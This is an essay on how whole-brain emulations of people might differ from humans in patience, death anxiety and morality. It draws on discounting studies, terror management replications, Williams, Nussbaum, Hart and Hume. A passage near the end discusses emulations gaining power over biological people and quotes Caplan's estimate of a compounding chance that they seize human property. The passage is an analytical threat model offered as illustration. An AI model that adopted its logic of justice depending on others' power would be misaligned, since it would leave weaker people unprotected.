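Few studies have measured what happens to patience when people expect to live longer. Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009), in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, interviewed 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where many people had HIV. The participants made nine choices, such as between 54 rand today and 80 rand in 30 days. They also said how sure they were that they would be alive in a year.

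| Own estimate of surviving the next year | People | Average discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 36 | 6.3% |
| 70–80% | 48 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% |

The people who most expected to die were the least patient, as the theory predicts. But those who felt certain of surviving were less patient than those who saw a small risk, and an emulation would be more like those who felt certain. The risk of death is also far too small to explain the discount rates directly. A 60% chance of surviving a year means a risk of death of about 0.14% a day, while the discount rate was 6.3% a day. The money was imaginary, and people who expect to die soon may differ from others in health, income or mood, so the pattern does not show that expecting to die made anyone impatient.

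Theories also disagree about how ageing should affect patience. Some biologists predict that middle-aged adults should be the most patient, and others that young adults should be less patient than older ones. Chao and colleagues found no relationship between patience and age, and earlier studies had conflicting results. We therefore can't say whether a person scanned at 25 would remain less patient than one scanned later in life.

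The arrival of HIV treatment in Malawi comes closer to an experiment. According to the American Economic Association, free antiretroviral therapy, which can keep people with HIV alive for many years, became available there in 2003. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler studied its effects using the fact that it reached some places before others. Where people could get treatment, they saved more and spent more on their children's education, especially if they did not have HIV. Baranov and Kohler attribute the effect to people's belief that they were less likely to die, rather than to better health or less time spent caring for the sick.

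This is good evidence that expecting a longer life changes what people do, even if their bodies have not changed. It is weaker evidence about patience, because someone who expects to reach old age has more years to pay for and may save more without caring any more about the future. Bommier calculates how large this effect can be by comparing a worker who faces the American death rates of 1950 with one who faces those of 2000. In the standard model, where mortality has almost no effect on impatience, wealth at retirement is 14% higher for the second worker. In his own model, it is 26% or 28% higher. So we cannot tell from savings alone how much of the rise in Malawi came from patience and how much from planning for a longer life.

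### What natural selection favours

Natural selection acts on descendants, so evolutionary models compare a birth now with a birth later. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the standard result:

favoured discount rate = population growth rate + death rate

A parent who puts off a birth may die first. Even a parent who survives falls behind, because everyone else's descendants have multiplied in the meantime. If the population grows by 2% a year and 1% of adults die each year, putting off births for a year is an advantage only if it produces roughly 3% more offspring.

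Making life safer does not necessarily lower this sum. If the death rate falls by one percentage point and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows one percentage point faster, and selection favours the same discount rate as before. Selection favours more patience in safer conditions only when something holds down births, such as a shortage of food or, for emulations, a shortage of computers.

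In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers (1994) derived a discount rate from how parents pass benefits to their children. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so help that reaches the child a generation later must do twice as much good to match help that the parent receives now. This gives a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, per generation, which is about 2% a year for humans. An emulation's copy would start with everything that the original had, so this reason for impatience would disappear in a population that reproduced only by copying.

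People are much less patient than these models predict. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age 60, and that for most of human evolution the population barely grew. Selection should then have favoured discount rates of 1% to 4%, but they cite modern measurements as high as 12% to 20%.

### Deaths that come all at once

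Robson and Samuelson think shared disasters may explain the gap. Suppose each survivor leaves two offspring, and half of the offspring survive to the next year on average. If each one lives or dies independently, the population stays the same size. Now suppose that 90% survive in good years and 10% in bad years, and that good and bad years are equally common. Average survival is still half. But a good year multiplies the population by 1.8 and a bad year by 0.2, so a good year and a bad year together leave it at 36% of its original size.

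Disasters like this slow long-run population growth, but if they strike all ages equally, they do not change the trade-off between having offspring earlier and later. Selection therefore favours a discount rate suited to the faster growth the population would have had if the same deaths had struck individuals independently. Hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2% a year, perhaps because researchers see them between crashes. But adding 2% to the death rates above gives a discount rate of only 3% to 6%. Crashes could explain a rate of 12% only if they had hidden much faster growth.

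Growiec and Prettner consider the extreme case of a disaster that kills everyone. They give each person a yearly risk m of dying while humanity survives, and a yearly risk M that humanity becomes extinct. People who care only about their own lives discount at roughly m + M, because either event would kill them. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, discount only at M, because someone will be there to enjoy the reward unless everyone has died. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, caring about descendants this much lowers the discount rate from 1.1% to 0.1%.

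Copies could give an emulation a reason to plan ahead, as children do for a family. If an emulated man cared about all his copies equally, the chance that one might be deleted would not be a reason to hurry. He would still have to allow for anything that could destroy them all, such as a flaw in the software they share. Moving some of them to a different system run by a different company would reduce that risk and give him more reason to plan ahead.

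In the same model, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient, which makes them less willing to pay now to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner see one exception, when people also believe that a particular measure would work. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether people behave this way, but emulations could respond the same way to a disaster that threatened them all.

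### Fast copies and fast clocks

Emulations that are safe from ageing and death might still be impatient if employers copy them in enormous numbers, as in Hanson's scenario. Suppose a population of emulations doubles every month, a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, a month. By Robson and Samuelson's rule, even if no emulation were ever deleted, selection would favour those that valued a reward half as much for each month they had to wait, and 99.98% less if they had to wait a year. Their discount rate would be over 400 times the 2% a year that Rogers derived.

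That calculation isn't a forecast. It assumes that emulations differ in patience, pass the difference on to their copies and use what they earn to make more copies. If employers instead decide whom to copy, they might prefer workers who can finish a long project. The population also can't keep doubling every month, because a single emulation would become more than eight billion in 33 months. Once computers ran short and growth stopped, there would no longer be a growing population to fall behind.

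Growiec and Prettner's model gives the opposite result for a growing family, where births lower the discount rate. They add up the welfare of every member, so the future counts for more when more people will be alive. Robson and Samuelson instead work out which habits would spread. An emulated woman who cared about the total welfare of her copies might therefore plan for the long term, yet her copies might be outnumbered by those of emulations that spent everything on further copying.

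Running speed could also make an emulation impatient. Suppose a person discounts the future by 2% for each year they experience, and an emulation of that person runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain. The emulation experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year, so its discount factor for that calendar year is exp(−1,000 × 0.02) = exp(−20), or about two billionths.

| Calendar delay | Value left at human speed | Value left at 1,000 times human speed |
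|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.99% | 95% |
| 1 month | 99.8% | 19% |
| 1 year | 98% | 0.0000002% |

This too is a calculation, and it assumes that discounting follows experienced time. Nobody has tested that assumption, because no one has lived at two different speeds. It seems plausible for simple waiting, since a month's wait for a delivery would feel like 83 years to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human. It is less plausible for plans made by calendar date, such as when to retire.

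Many of the dangers to an emulation would keep to calendar time. A fire or a bankruptcy is no more likely this year because the emulation is thinking faster. With a hazard rate h per calendar year, a discount rate r per experienced year and a speed s, the total is

discount rate per calendar year = h + (r × s)

If h is 0.01, r is 0.02 and s is 1,000, the total is 20.01. Making this emulation perfectly safe would lower the total by only 0.01.

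Slowing an emulation down would increase its patience far more. An emulation that asked someone to pause it for a year would experience no delay, and would have to allow only for the 1% risk that it never woke up. It would still miss a year of work and learning, so the losses from waiting that Mell and colleagues describe would remain. It would also have to trust whoever was meant to restart it.

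### Habits, plans and copies

Suppose researchers scan the woman who was indifferent between £100 now and £130 in a year. They run her emulation at human speed, with good backups and a 0.01% annual risk of permanent deletion. At first her patience should hardly change, because the scan copies her habits and, on the standard calculation, a 1% risk of death accounted for only £1.30 of the £30 she demanded for waiting.

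Other changes could affect her patience more. A faithful body that made her hungry when she was short of money might keep her as impatient as before. A harmless body that never got hungry, or the absence of hunger signals, might make her somewhat more patient. She might also become more patient after years of reliable payments, as she learned to trust promises. An engineer could reduce her discounting directly by editing her brain, whatever risks she faced.

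Her reasoned plans could change much more than her habits. If a fund pays out in a year, a 1% yearly risk of death gives her a 99% chance of collecting. With a 0.01% yearly risk of deletion instead, her chance is 99.99%, a difference she would hardly notice. If the fund pays out in 100 years, the same reduction in risk raises her chance from 37% to 99%. Safety therefore makes the greatest difference to plans that outlast a human life, which people have little experience of making for themselves.

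An emulated woman might still find it hard to act on such a plan. Discounted at 25% a year, a reward a century away has almost no present value, so every ordinary temptation would seem more attractive. She could deal with this as people do now, by committing herself in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savers who put Christmas money into accounts they can't easily draw on, and pigeons that learn to commit to the larger, later reward. She could lock up her savings for a century, provided she did so when she was thinking about the future.

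Selection would change which habits were common among emulations without changing any one emulation's habits or plans. A society could fill with impatient emulations even if each were exactly as patient as on the day of the scan, because the patient ones might have put off copying themselves until the computers were full. A visitor might wrongly conclude that endless life had made people live for the moment.

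## Do people's values depend on knowing that they will die?

The risk of death could make a blackbird impatient even though the bird has no idea that it will die. People know that they will die, and the thought can distress them even when they are in no danger. Psychologists call this distress death anxiety, and some believe it underlies much of what people value, including their country, their religion and the work they hope to leave behind. Some philosophers argue that a life without death would be tedious, or that nothing in it could matter. If these psychologists or philosophers are right, an emulation that expects to live for thousands of years might stop caring about things that the original person cared about.

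### From Becker to the laboratory

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that humans strive to survive, as other animals do, but are the only animals that can think far enough ahead to know they will die. He thought nobody could function while feeling the full terror of this, so people push it out of mind. They attach themselves to something that will outlast them, such as a faith, a nation or a body of work, and feel that part of them will live on in it.

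In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed Becker's idea into terror management theory. If defending their culture protects people from death anxiety, they should defend it harder after thinking about death. Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues tested this in 1989 by asking municipal court judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had just written about their own death set bail at an average of $455, compared with $50 for the other judges.

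In the standard version of the experiment, participants describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, then write down what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025, *Registered Replication Report*). A comparison group writes about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. After a short distraction, everyone rates two essays, one favourable to their country and one critical of it, and the writers of both. In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the comparison group did.

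### Many Labs 4

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people at 21 American laboratories. They wanted to find out whether advice from the original researchers helps a replication succeed. About half the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure that included such advice, while the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect, so the comparison could not show whether advice helps.

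The study ran between September 2016 and May 2017. At least one of the original researchers said they would not have run it then, when Donald Trump's election may have changed how Americans reacted to essays about America. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in some political climates.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected in 2020 that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's published plan required, which was at least 40 in each condition, or 80 per laboratory. When they excluded these laboratories and any that had not followed the expert procedure, they found a statistically significant effect.

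In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sets of rules and many others. The table gives some of their estimates in standard deviations. A positive number means thinking about death made people more pro-American.

| People counted | Number | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with complete data | 2,211 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
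| Expert procedure, laboratories with over 80 people | 699 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| The same, white and born in the US | 378 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| The same, and strongly identifying as American | 225 | 0.18 | −0.12 to 0.49 |

The estimate rises as the rules get closer to what the critics wanted, but the last row keeps only a tenth of the data and its interval still includes zero. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 combinations of rules. The data favoured no effect under 43 of them and slightly favoured an effect under the other two. With everyone included, the data were about ten times more likely if thinking about death did nothing than if it had the same positive effect everywhere. The critics may be right about the plan, but following it leaves too few people to establish the effect.

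### Eight hundred other studies

One failed replication might not matter much if hundreds of other experiments had succeeded. A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 of them and found an average correlation of 0.35 between thinking about death and the outcomes that the theory predicted. Chen, Heine and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies with several methods for correcting publication bias, and the methods disagreed. They conclude that some of the studies detected real effects but that many individual findings may be spurious, and they advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18. To turn a correlation r into a difference between two groups of equal size, use

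difference in standard deviations = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.18 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two groups. Past studies averaged only about 28 people per group. A study of that size would detect such a difference a little more than a quarter of the time, while one with 200 people per group would detect it about 95% of the time.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile commentary on the review, disputes even the smaller correlation. It reanalyses the same data and concludes that chance and selective publication could have produced almost all the significant results. Its tone is harsher than its statistics justify, since one of its own models, in which every study has a small real effect, fits the data equally well. But both sides accept the most important point here, that nobody can tell which of the published experiments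 to believe.

Other attempts to repeat particular findings have also failed, including a set reported by Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) in *Not so terrifying after all?*. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes a failed Spanish attempt to repeat a 2001 finding that people who think about death prefer to read that humans are unlike other animals. That finding had supported the view that people are disgusted by their own animal nature because it reminds them of death.

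Thinking about death may make people follow whichever social norm they have in mind at the time, in which case researchers who look only for patriotism would miss the effect. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) combined 64 estimates of this effect in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and got 0.34 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

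The writing task does bring death to mind, but only slightly. Rife and colleagues tested more than 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries and asked some of them to complete fragments such as COFF_ _, which could be "coffee" or "coffin". Out of six possible death-related words, students who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more than those who had written about dental pain. Rife and colleagues suggest that this increase may be too small to change anyone's attitudes, even if the theory is correct.

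Their result is also a problem for the theory. Its supporters put a distraction before the essays because they think people first suppress thoughts of death, which then rebound. But students who had a delay produced fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the test. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that the theory requires the opposite.

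All these experiments compare people who have just thought about death with people who have not, but everyone in both groups has known for years that they will die. Becker could be right that this lifelong knowledge shapes what people value, even if writing about death for five minutes has no further effect. The failures remove the main evidence that an emulation's values would change if it lost that knowledge, but they do not show that its values would stay the same.

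### Would an emulation still be afraid of dying?

Linssen and Lemmens start from Becker's theory and give three arguments that death anxiety would persist after uploading, the conversion of a person into an emulation.

The risk of death never reaches zero, and news of a war could still remind people of it. They would also get used to each level of safety and start asking for more. Linssen and Lemmens compare this with terrorism, which frightens people who have almost no chance of being its victims.

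The premise is true, but Becker was writing about a death that is certain. An emulation that faced the same small risk every year would certainly die eventually, since its chance of surviving keeps shrinking towards zero. If engineers kept reducing the risk, however, it might not. Suppose the risk of permanent deletion is 0.01% a year for the first century and halves in each century after that. Added up over all time, the risks come to

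1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

so the emulation has about a 98% chance of never dying. No engineer could guarantee progress like that for ever, and the universe may not supply energy for ever either. But an emulated woman could reasonably see her death as something that might happen, as a house fire might, and people can live calmly with the risk of a fire. Linssen and Lemmens also concede that she would see fewer reminders of death, with no ageing friends and few funerals.

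Religious people offer a rough comparison, because many expect to survive their own death. In *The religious correlates of death anxiety*, Jong, Ross and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that more religious people were only slightly less anxious about death. Expecting to live on may therefore give less relief than one would think. But a believer may have doubts or fear divine punishment, whereas an emulated woman could check that her backups worked.

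The second reason is that someone with a longer life has more to lose. Becker wrote that if people lived for 900 years, a stupid accident would be "10 times more absurd" and so ten times more threatening. Bommier's model of impatience relied on similar reasoning, since a safer emulation has more life to lose. A person with a constant 1% yearly risk of death has 100 years left on average, so the coming year's risk takes away an average of one year of life. A person with a 0.01% risk has 10,000 years left on average and also stands to lose one year, so the safer person has as much reason to take precautions. But fear doesn't follow this arithmetic closely. People of 20 have several times as many years to lose as people of 80, and they do not seem to feel several times as much dread.

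The third reason is that any body limits its owner. A virtual body might have clumsy controls, and its owner would still have to look and behave in ways that other people could understand. Linssen and Lemmens think people would meet such limits daily, which would sustain their death anxiety.

This is the weakest of the three, because frustration is not fear of death. Becker thought the body frightens people because its illness, ageing and excretion remind them that it is an animal's body and will die. A clumsy robot arm has none of these associations. Linssen and Lemmens offer no evidence that restrictions make people anxious about death, though they suggest measuring this anxiety in virtual worlds. By Becker's reasoning, the choice of virtual body would matter for another reason. Unlike a harmless body, a realistic one that blistered, ached and caught colds would keep reminding its owner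 of death, even though it could not kill them.

They also describe a virtual-reality study in which researchers promised to store an avatar of each participant for future generations. When the researchers admitted that they would not keep the avatars, the participants became so angry that the team abandoned the study. The participants may have been angry because they wanted a kind of immortality, but they may also have been angry about being lied to.

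### Less war, or less ambition?

Supporters of terror management theory say that it helps explain prejudice and war. If so, freeing people from death could make them more peaceful. But Linssen and Lemmens mention a worry that follows from the same theory, that people who were sure they would continue to exist might become passive and bored, and no longer feel a need to leave anything behind.

The hope and the worry both assume that people's commitments depend on death anxiety. If thinking about death has little or no effect on patriotism, we have little reason to expect an emulated nationalist to become less patriotic, or an emulated composer to stop writing. They learned to care about these things from parents, teachers and years of practice, and a scan would copy what they learned.

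Some people say that fear of death drives them. In Thinking Complete's *My attitude towards death*, a blogger says that part of him wants to stay afraid so that he will stay ambitious. He also says that love of life, which he distinguishes from this fear, gives him a separate reason to want to live, and that excitement and interest have motivated him well enough. This is one person's introspection, but it shows how someone could lose the fear and keep the ambition.

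He also expects that people who could copy themselves might stop thinking about their own survival and think instead about whether some copy survives. An emulation might then feel little anxiety about being deleted, even if it were no safer than before.

### Elina Makropulos is bored

The philosophical arguments do not depend on death anxiety. The best known is in Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old because an elixir of life has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries. Everything bores her, so she refuses to drink the elixir again and dies.

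Williams thinks that this would happen to anyone. He argues that what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, give us a reason to go on living. Most people also want to be free of toothache next year if they are alive then, but that desire gives them no reason to be alive. A person with a fairly fixed character has a limited set of categorical desires, and in a long enough life will satisfy them or grow tired of them. If the person's character keeps changing, new desires can replace the old ones, but it becomes unclear why someone today should care about living on as somebody so different.

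The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are self-exhausting, meaning that having them once is enough. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can overcome a fear of heights has no need to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable. People would tire of them without a break, but the desire for them returns after a while, so a person who spaced them well might enjoy them forever.

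Fischer's reply answers the worry about boredom better than the worry about losing categorical desires. Someone can look forward to a good dinner next Tuesday, but it is less obvious that an endless series of dinners gives them a reason to live for another thousand years. But many contented old people seem to live largely for meals, music and company, and few people would call their lives pointless.

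He also answers the part of the argument about character. People already change a great deal between 15 and 50, and a teenager can still care about being alive at 50. If the change happens gradually, for reasons the person would accept, they can care at each stage about who they will be at the next. An engineer who rewrote an emulation's desires overnight would break that connection, even if the new desires were better.

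Makropulos is also a poor example of a long life in general, because everyone around her grows old and dies. An emulation could have friends who have lived as long as it has.

Unlike arguments that apply only to an endless life, the argument from boredom would apply to an emulation, since Makropulos was bored well before she was 400. On the blog Thinking Complete, a writer who wants to live for a very long time admits that he finds it hard to imagine what career success would be like over thousands of years. But six-year-olds cannot imagine wanting most of what adults want, and they still come to want it when they grow up.

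Williams argued that removing boredom would only make a person less aware of how poor their circumstances were, without improving them. On his view, boredom resembles pain because it can signal that something is wrong. An emulation without it might repeat the same empty day for centuries. Someone who enjoys Fischer's repeatable pleasures is in a different position, because each dinner really is good.

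Even if Williams is right, his argument gives us a reason to want death to be available, but not necessarily to want it soon. Makropulos can stop taking the elixir and die. Linssen and Lemmens note that uploaded people whom nobody could delete would be trapped. An emulation that controlled its own deletion could die when it no longer wanted to live. One of Hanson's emulated workers, whose employer owned the hardware, might not have that choice.

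### Courage and love without death

Martha Nussbaum once argued that mortality makes many human virtues possible. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), she considered the Greek gods, who cannot die. They cannot be courageous as humans can, because courage means risking death or serious harm. They have less opportunity for generosity, because they lose little by giving. Their love seems less serious than that of people who would die for each other or who know that they will be parted.

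She later revised this view in *The Damage of Death* (2013), accepting that a life without death could still contain effort, pain and loss, and that these are enough to make many of the things she had valued possible. Her earlier argument therefore applies mainly to beings that are safe from all serious harm, of which death is only one kind.

An emulation can lose a great deal. An emulated man shows courage if he gives evidence against the company that runs his hardware, though not if he drives his robot body into a burning building and can order another one tomorrow. He is generous if he gives away computing time and has to run more slowly for a month as a result. His wife might leave him, or she might be able to afford to run a thousand times faster than he can, so that she lives through nearly three years in each of his days and may forget a question before he answers it.

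Some kinds of courage and devotion would become rarer, because fewer situations would call for them. People in peaceful countries also face few such situations, and most of them never risk their lives for anyone.

### A deadline that never gets closer

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means giving it time that could have gone to something else, and that this matters because our time is limited. Our lives also have stages, such as childhood and old age, and much of what we count as success depends on the stage a person has reached. He doubts that a being who lived forever would need to decide what mattered most, or could value things as we do.

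An emulation can die, so claims about immortal beings do not strictly apply to it, but its situation can be close to immortality. An emulated woman with a constant 0.01% yearly risk of deletion has an average of 10,000 years left, and if she survives the next thousand years, she will still have an average of 10,000 years left. If she puts off learning the piano for a century, there is only about a 1% chance that she will die first, so death would give her hardly any reason to choose between the piano and the violin.

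An emulated woman who could never die would still face limits on what she could do. Her daughter will be six for only a year, a friend may move away, and a job will go to whoever applies first. Computing time costs money, so she may also have to choose what to use it for. She could send one copy of herself to her daughter's school play and another to a concert on the same evening, but unless someone could merge their memories, neither copy would have been to both.

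Scarcity of this kind may be enough for people to value things, but it cannot give a whole life a shape, with a youth to prepare in and an old age to look back from. An emulation might have to find that shape in its projects or friendships, and nobody knows how well that would work over thousands of years.

Scheffler's book also contains a thought experiment that makes our own deaths seem less important to what we value. Suppose you will live out a normal life, but everyone on Earth will be killed thirty days after you die. He expects that many people would lose heart, and that projects such as trying to cure cancer would seem pointless. If he is right, much of what people value depends on other people living after them. A cancer researcher who became an emulation could stop fearing her own death and keep her reason for working, as long as there were still people who could get cancer.

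## Would an invulnerable mind still protect vulnerable ones?

A cancer researcher who became an emulation would no longer have a body that could fail, but she would still work for people who did. Some philosophers have argued that rules against killing and stealing exist because people can hurt one another. If so, someone whom nobody can hurt might have less reason to follow those rules. Psychologists have also found that people take some kinds of suffering less seriously when they aren't going through them.

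### Hart's giant land crabs

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract their food from the air. Because nobody could injure them or starve them by stealing their crops, rules against violence and theft would not be necessary in the way they are for us. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart writes that if people could no longer harm one another, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would vanish.

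This is a modest claim, since other reasons could remain. Hart is asking what rules a society needs if its members want to survive, not what makes killing wrong.

Emulations are only partly like the invulnerable, crab-like people Hart imagined. In a virtual city where punches did no damage, a law against punching might matter about as much as a law against shouting. But anyone with access to the hardware could delete or alter an emulation, so by Hart's argument emulations would have a strong reason to forbid that. They would also need rules about property and promises, because computing time costs money.

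Hart's argument also relies on people being roughly equal in power. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so no one person can dominate the rest for long, and everyone gains from a system of mutual restraint. If some people were vastly stronger, Hart thinks the weak would have to accept the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of the strong. A group of emulations that thought a thousand times faster than humans, and never all slept at once, might be that much stronger than biological people.

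A society can also survive while protecting only some of its members. In Hart's example, from *Huckleberry Finn*, Aunt Sally asks whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck says no, it killed a black man, and she replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. Slave owners could carefully respect one another's rights and still think like this. Hart's argument therefore gives emulations a reason to protect one another, but perhaps no reason to protect anyone else.

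### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume had gone further two centuries earlier in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, is a virtue only because it is useful. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concluded that compassion would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

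How Hume's argument applies to two emulations depends on who controls the hardware. If each owns a machine and wants to trade with the other, both gain from keeping their promises. If one owns the machine that runs the other, the emulation without a machine is in the position of Hume's creatures. Hume thought justice would be pointless among completely self-sufficient beings, so two emulations that never needed anything from anyone would have no use for it.

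The weaker side could change from emulations to biological people. Laboratory staff could switch off the first emulation without fear of retaliation. In a society like the one Hanson describes, where emulations do nearly all the work, biological people might be weaker. They could still have influence if they owned the power stations, and Hume accepted that power need not be physical. He thought women could often overcome men's tyranny through charm and persuasion, although men were stronger. On his account, biological people would be safer if emulations continued to depend on something biological people controlled. Making emulations completely secure would remove one reason for them to act justly.

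Hanson expects emulations to spare biological people for a similar reason. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on and because workers have social ties to retirees. Emulations would rely on a similar system when they retired.

Caplan replies that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance of it happening within a human year at around 40%. That takes about 100 generations:

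1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, 40 generations would pass in one calendar year, and a 0.5% risk per generation would compound to 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and Caplan expects employers to copy such docile people that emulations would be no serious threat. But his calculation shows how a small risk per generation could become a large one for people who live at ordinary speed.

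### Duties to people who can't fight back

Hume's own examples suggest that kindness alone is poor protection for the weak. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the position of the stronger creatures, and that Europeans then abandoned humanity as well as justice in their treatment of them.

Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that the weak creatures can resent their inferior status, even though their masters never feel the effects of that resentment. This makes Hume's conclusion harder to accept, because a creature that resents being robbed believes that someone has wronged it. If robbing a strong man wrongs him, it is hard to see why robbing him would stop being wrong after he breaks his arm.

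Many philosophers instead base duties on the interests of the person who needs protection. Hurting a baby is wrong because of what it does to the baby, even though the baby cannot retaliate or bargain. On this view, an emulated woman's safety changes what other people owe her, since nobody needs to pull her virtual hand off a harmless stove, but it doesn't reduce what she owes them. Her safety could even increase her duties, because she could send a robot body into a burning house for the price of a replacement, while a firefighter would have to risk his life.

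This reply gives her a reason to protect people, but she might still not want to. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) suggests where the motive might come from. He argues that people learn to think for themselves only because others looked after them when they were helpless, with no assurance of getting anything in return. In these relationships they learn virtues such as generosity towards people in need. They often can't return the care to those who gave it, so they care for somebody else instead.

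A scan of an adult's brain would copy what she had learned from being a child. Hart distinguishes the causes of a moral code from the reasons for it, and gives upbringing as an example of a possible cause. Childhood dependence could be both a cause of the emulated woman's moral code and a reason for it. It may have made her kind, and if MacIntyre is right, it also left her with a debt that would remain even if her kindness wore off over several centuries.

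MacIntyre also stresses that anyone may become ill, disabled or frail, so when we look at a person who needs care, we see what could happen to us. This part of his case would apply less well to her, because an emulation whose body cannot be harmed could not expect to need nursing, though it might need someone to repair its files. A mind grown from a simulated cell would never have needed nursing, but it would still have depended on others to teach it to speak.

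### Judging pain without being in pain

To protect other people's interests, an emulation would have to know how badly something hurts them. People born unable to feel pain sometimes underestimate other people's injuries, but people who can feel pain may do so too when they are comfortable. Psychologists call this an empathy gap. We can remember that something hurt, and even how it compared with other pains, but we can't bring the feeling back.

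Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein tested how being in pain affects moral judgment in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011). They ran four experiments in which people judged interrogation methods, some while feeling a mild version of the pain the method causes. People in pain were more likely to call the method torture or unethical. The fourth experiment indicated that this was because people who were not in pain underestimated how much the method hurts, rather than because people in pain exaggerated it.

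In a related law article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that the people who decide what counts as torture are rarely in pain, hungry or afraid when they decide, so they define it too narrowly. Emulated legislators in bodies that cannot be hurt would never feel any of these. If they set the rules for a prison holding biological people, they might allow cells that were far too cold.

The experiments measured opinions about interrogation, which may differ from how people treat someone in front of them. Discomfort might also make people stricter about everything, as it seemed to when volunteers with a hand in ice water judged ordinary offences more harshly, though the fourth experiment is some evidence against that explanation. Nobody knows whether the gap widens with time, so an emulated judge who had not felt cold for a century might be no worse at imagining it than a human judge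 in a heated courtroom. To imagine it better, she could switch to a faithful body and sit in a cold virtual cell before ruling.

### Does having suffered make people kinder?

An emulated adult would remember illness and injury, but those memories might not make her sympathetic. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that having been through a hardship can make people less sympathetic to someone who fails to cope with it.

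Their first study took place at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people enter icy water. The 54 participants read about Pat, who meant to take part but left because he could not stand the cold. Researchers randomly assigned participants to read the story either before their own plunge or within a week afterwards. In the second study, 135 students judged an employee who was too tired to finish a memory test. Some judged him after 20 minutes of memorising nine-digit numbers for the same test, some a week after taking it, and some without taking it. In the third, 227 Americans read about an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and began selling drugs.

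| Average rating | Going through it now | Been through it | Never been through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for Pat (1 to 7) | Not tested | 3.54 | 4.60 |
| Competence of the employee (0 to 100) | 54.29 | 41.86 | 47.37 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.36 | 4.78 |

People who had been through the hardship were the harshest each time. Ruttan and her colleagues think this is because these people could no longer feel how hard it had been but knew they had managed it. People who had once been unemployed also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this belief statistically explained part of their lack of compassion. In a fourth study, people who had been through a hardship were harsher than others towards someone who failed to cope, but more favourable towards someone who coped. In a fifth, people expected that going through a hardship would make others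 more forgiving of failure.

The main tests in the second and third studies compared people who had been through the hardship with the other two groups combined. People who had been through it were about 0.3 standard deviations harsher than those who never had, which is a fairly small difference. Unemployment also wasn't randomly assigned, so those who had found work again may have differed in other ways.

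Other research links hardship with compassion. Ruttan and colleagues cite a study in which people who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and *Compassion Born of Suffering* argues that adversity in general may enhance compassion. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which students watched an actor posing as a fellow student struggle through a boring task, although he had said he was ill and had a doctor's appointment. Students who had faced more adversity reported more empathy, and greater empathy was linked to giving him more help. The findings are compatible if people who have suffered sympathise with someone who is struggling but lose patience with someone who gives up.

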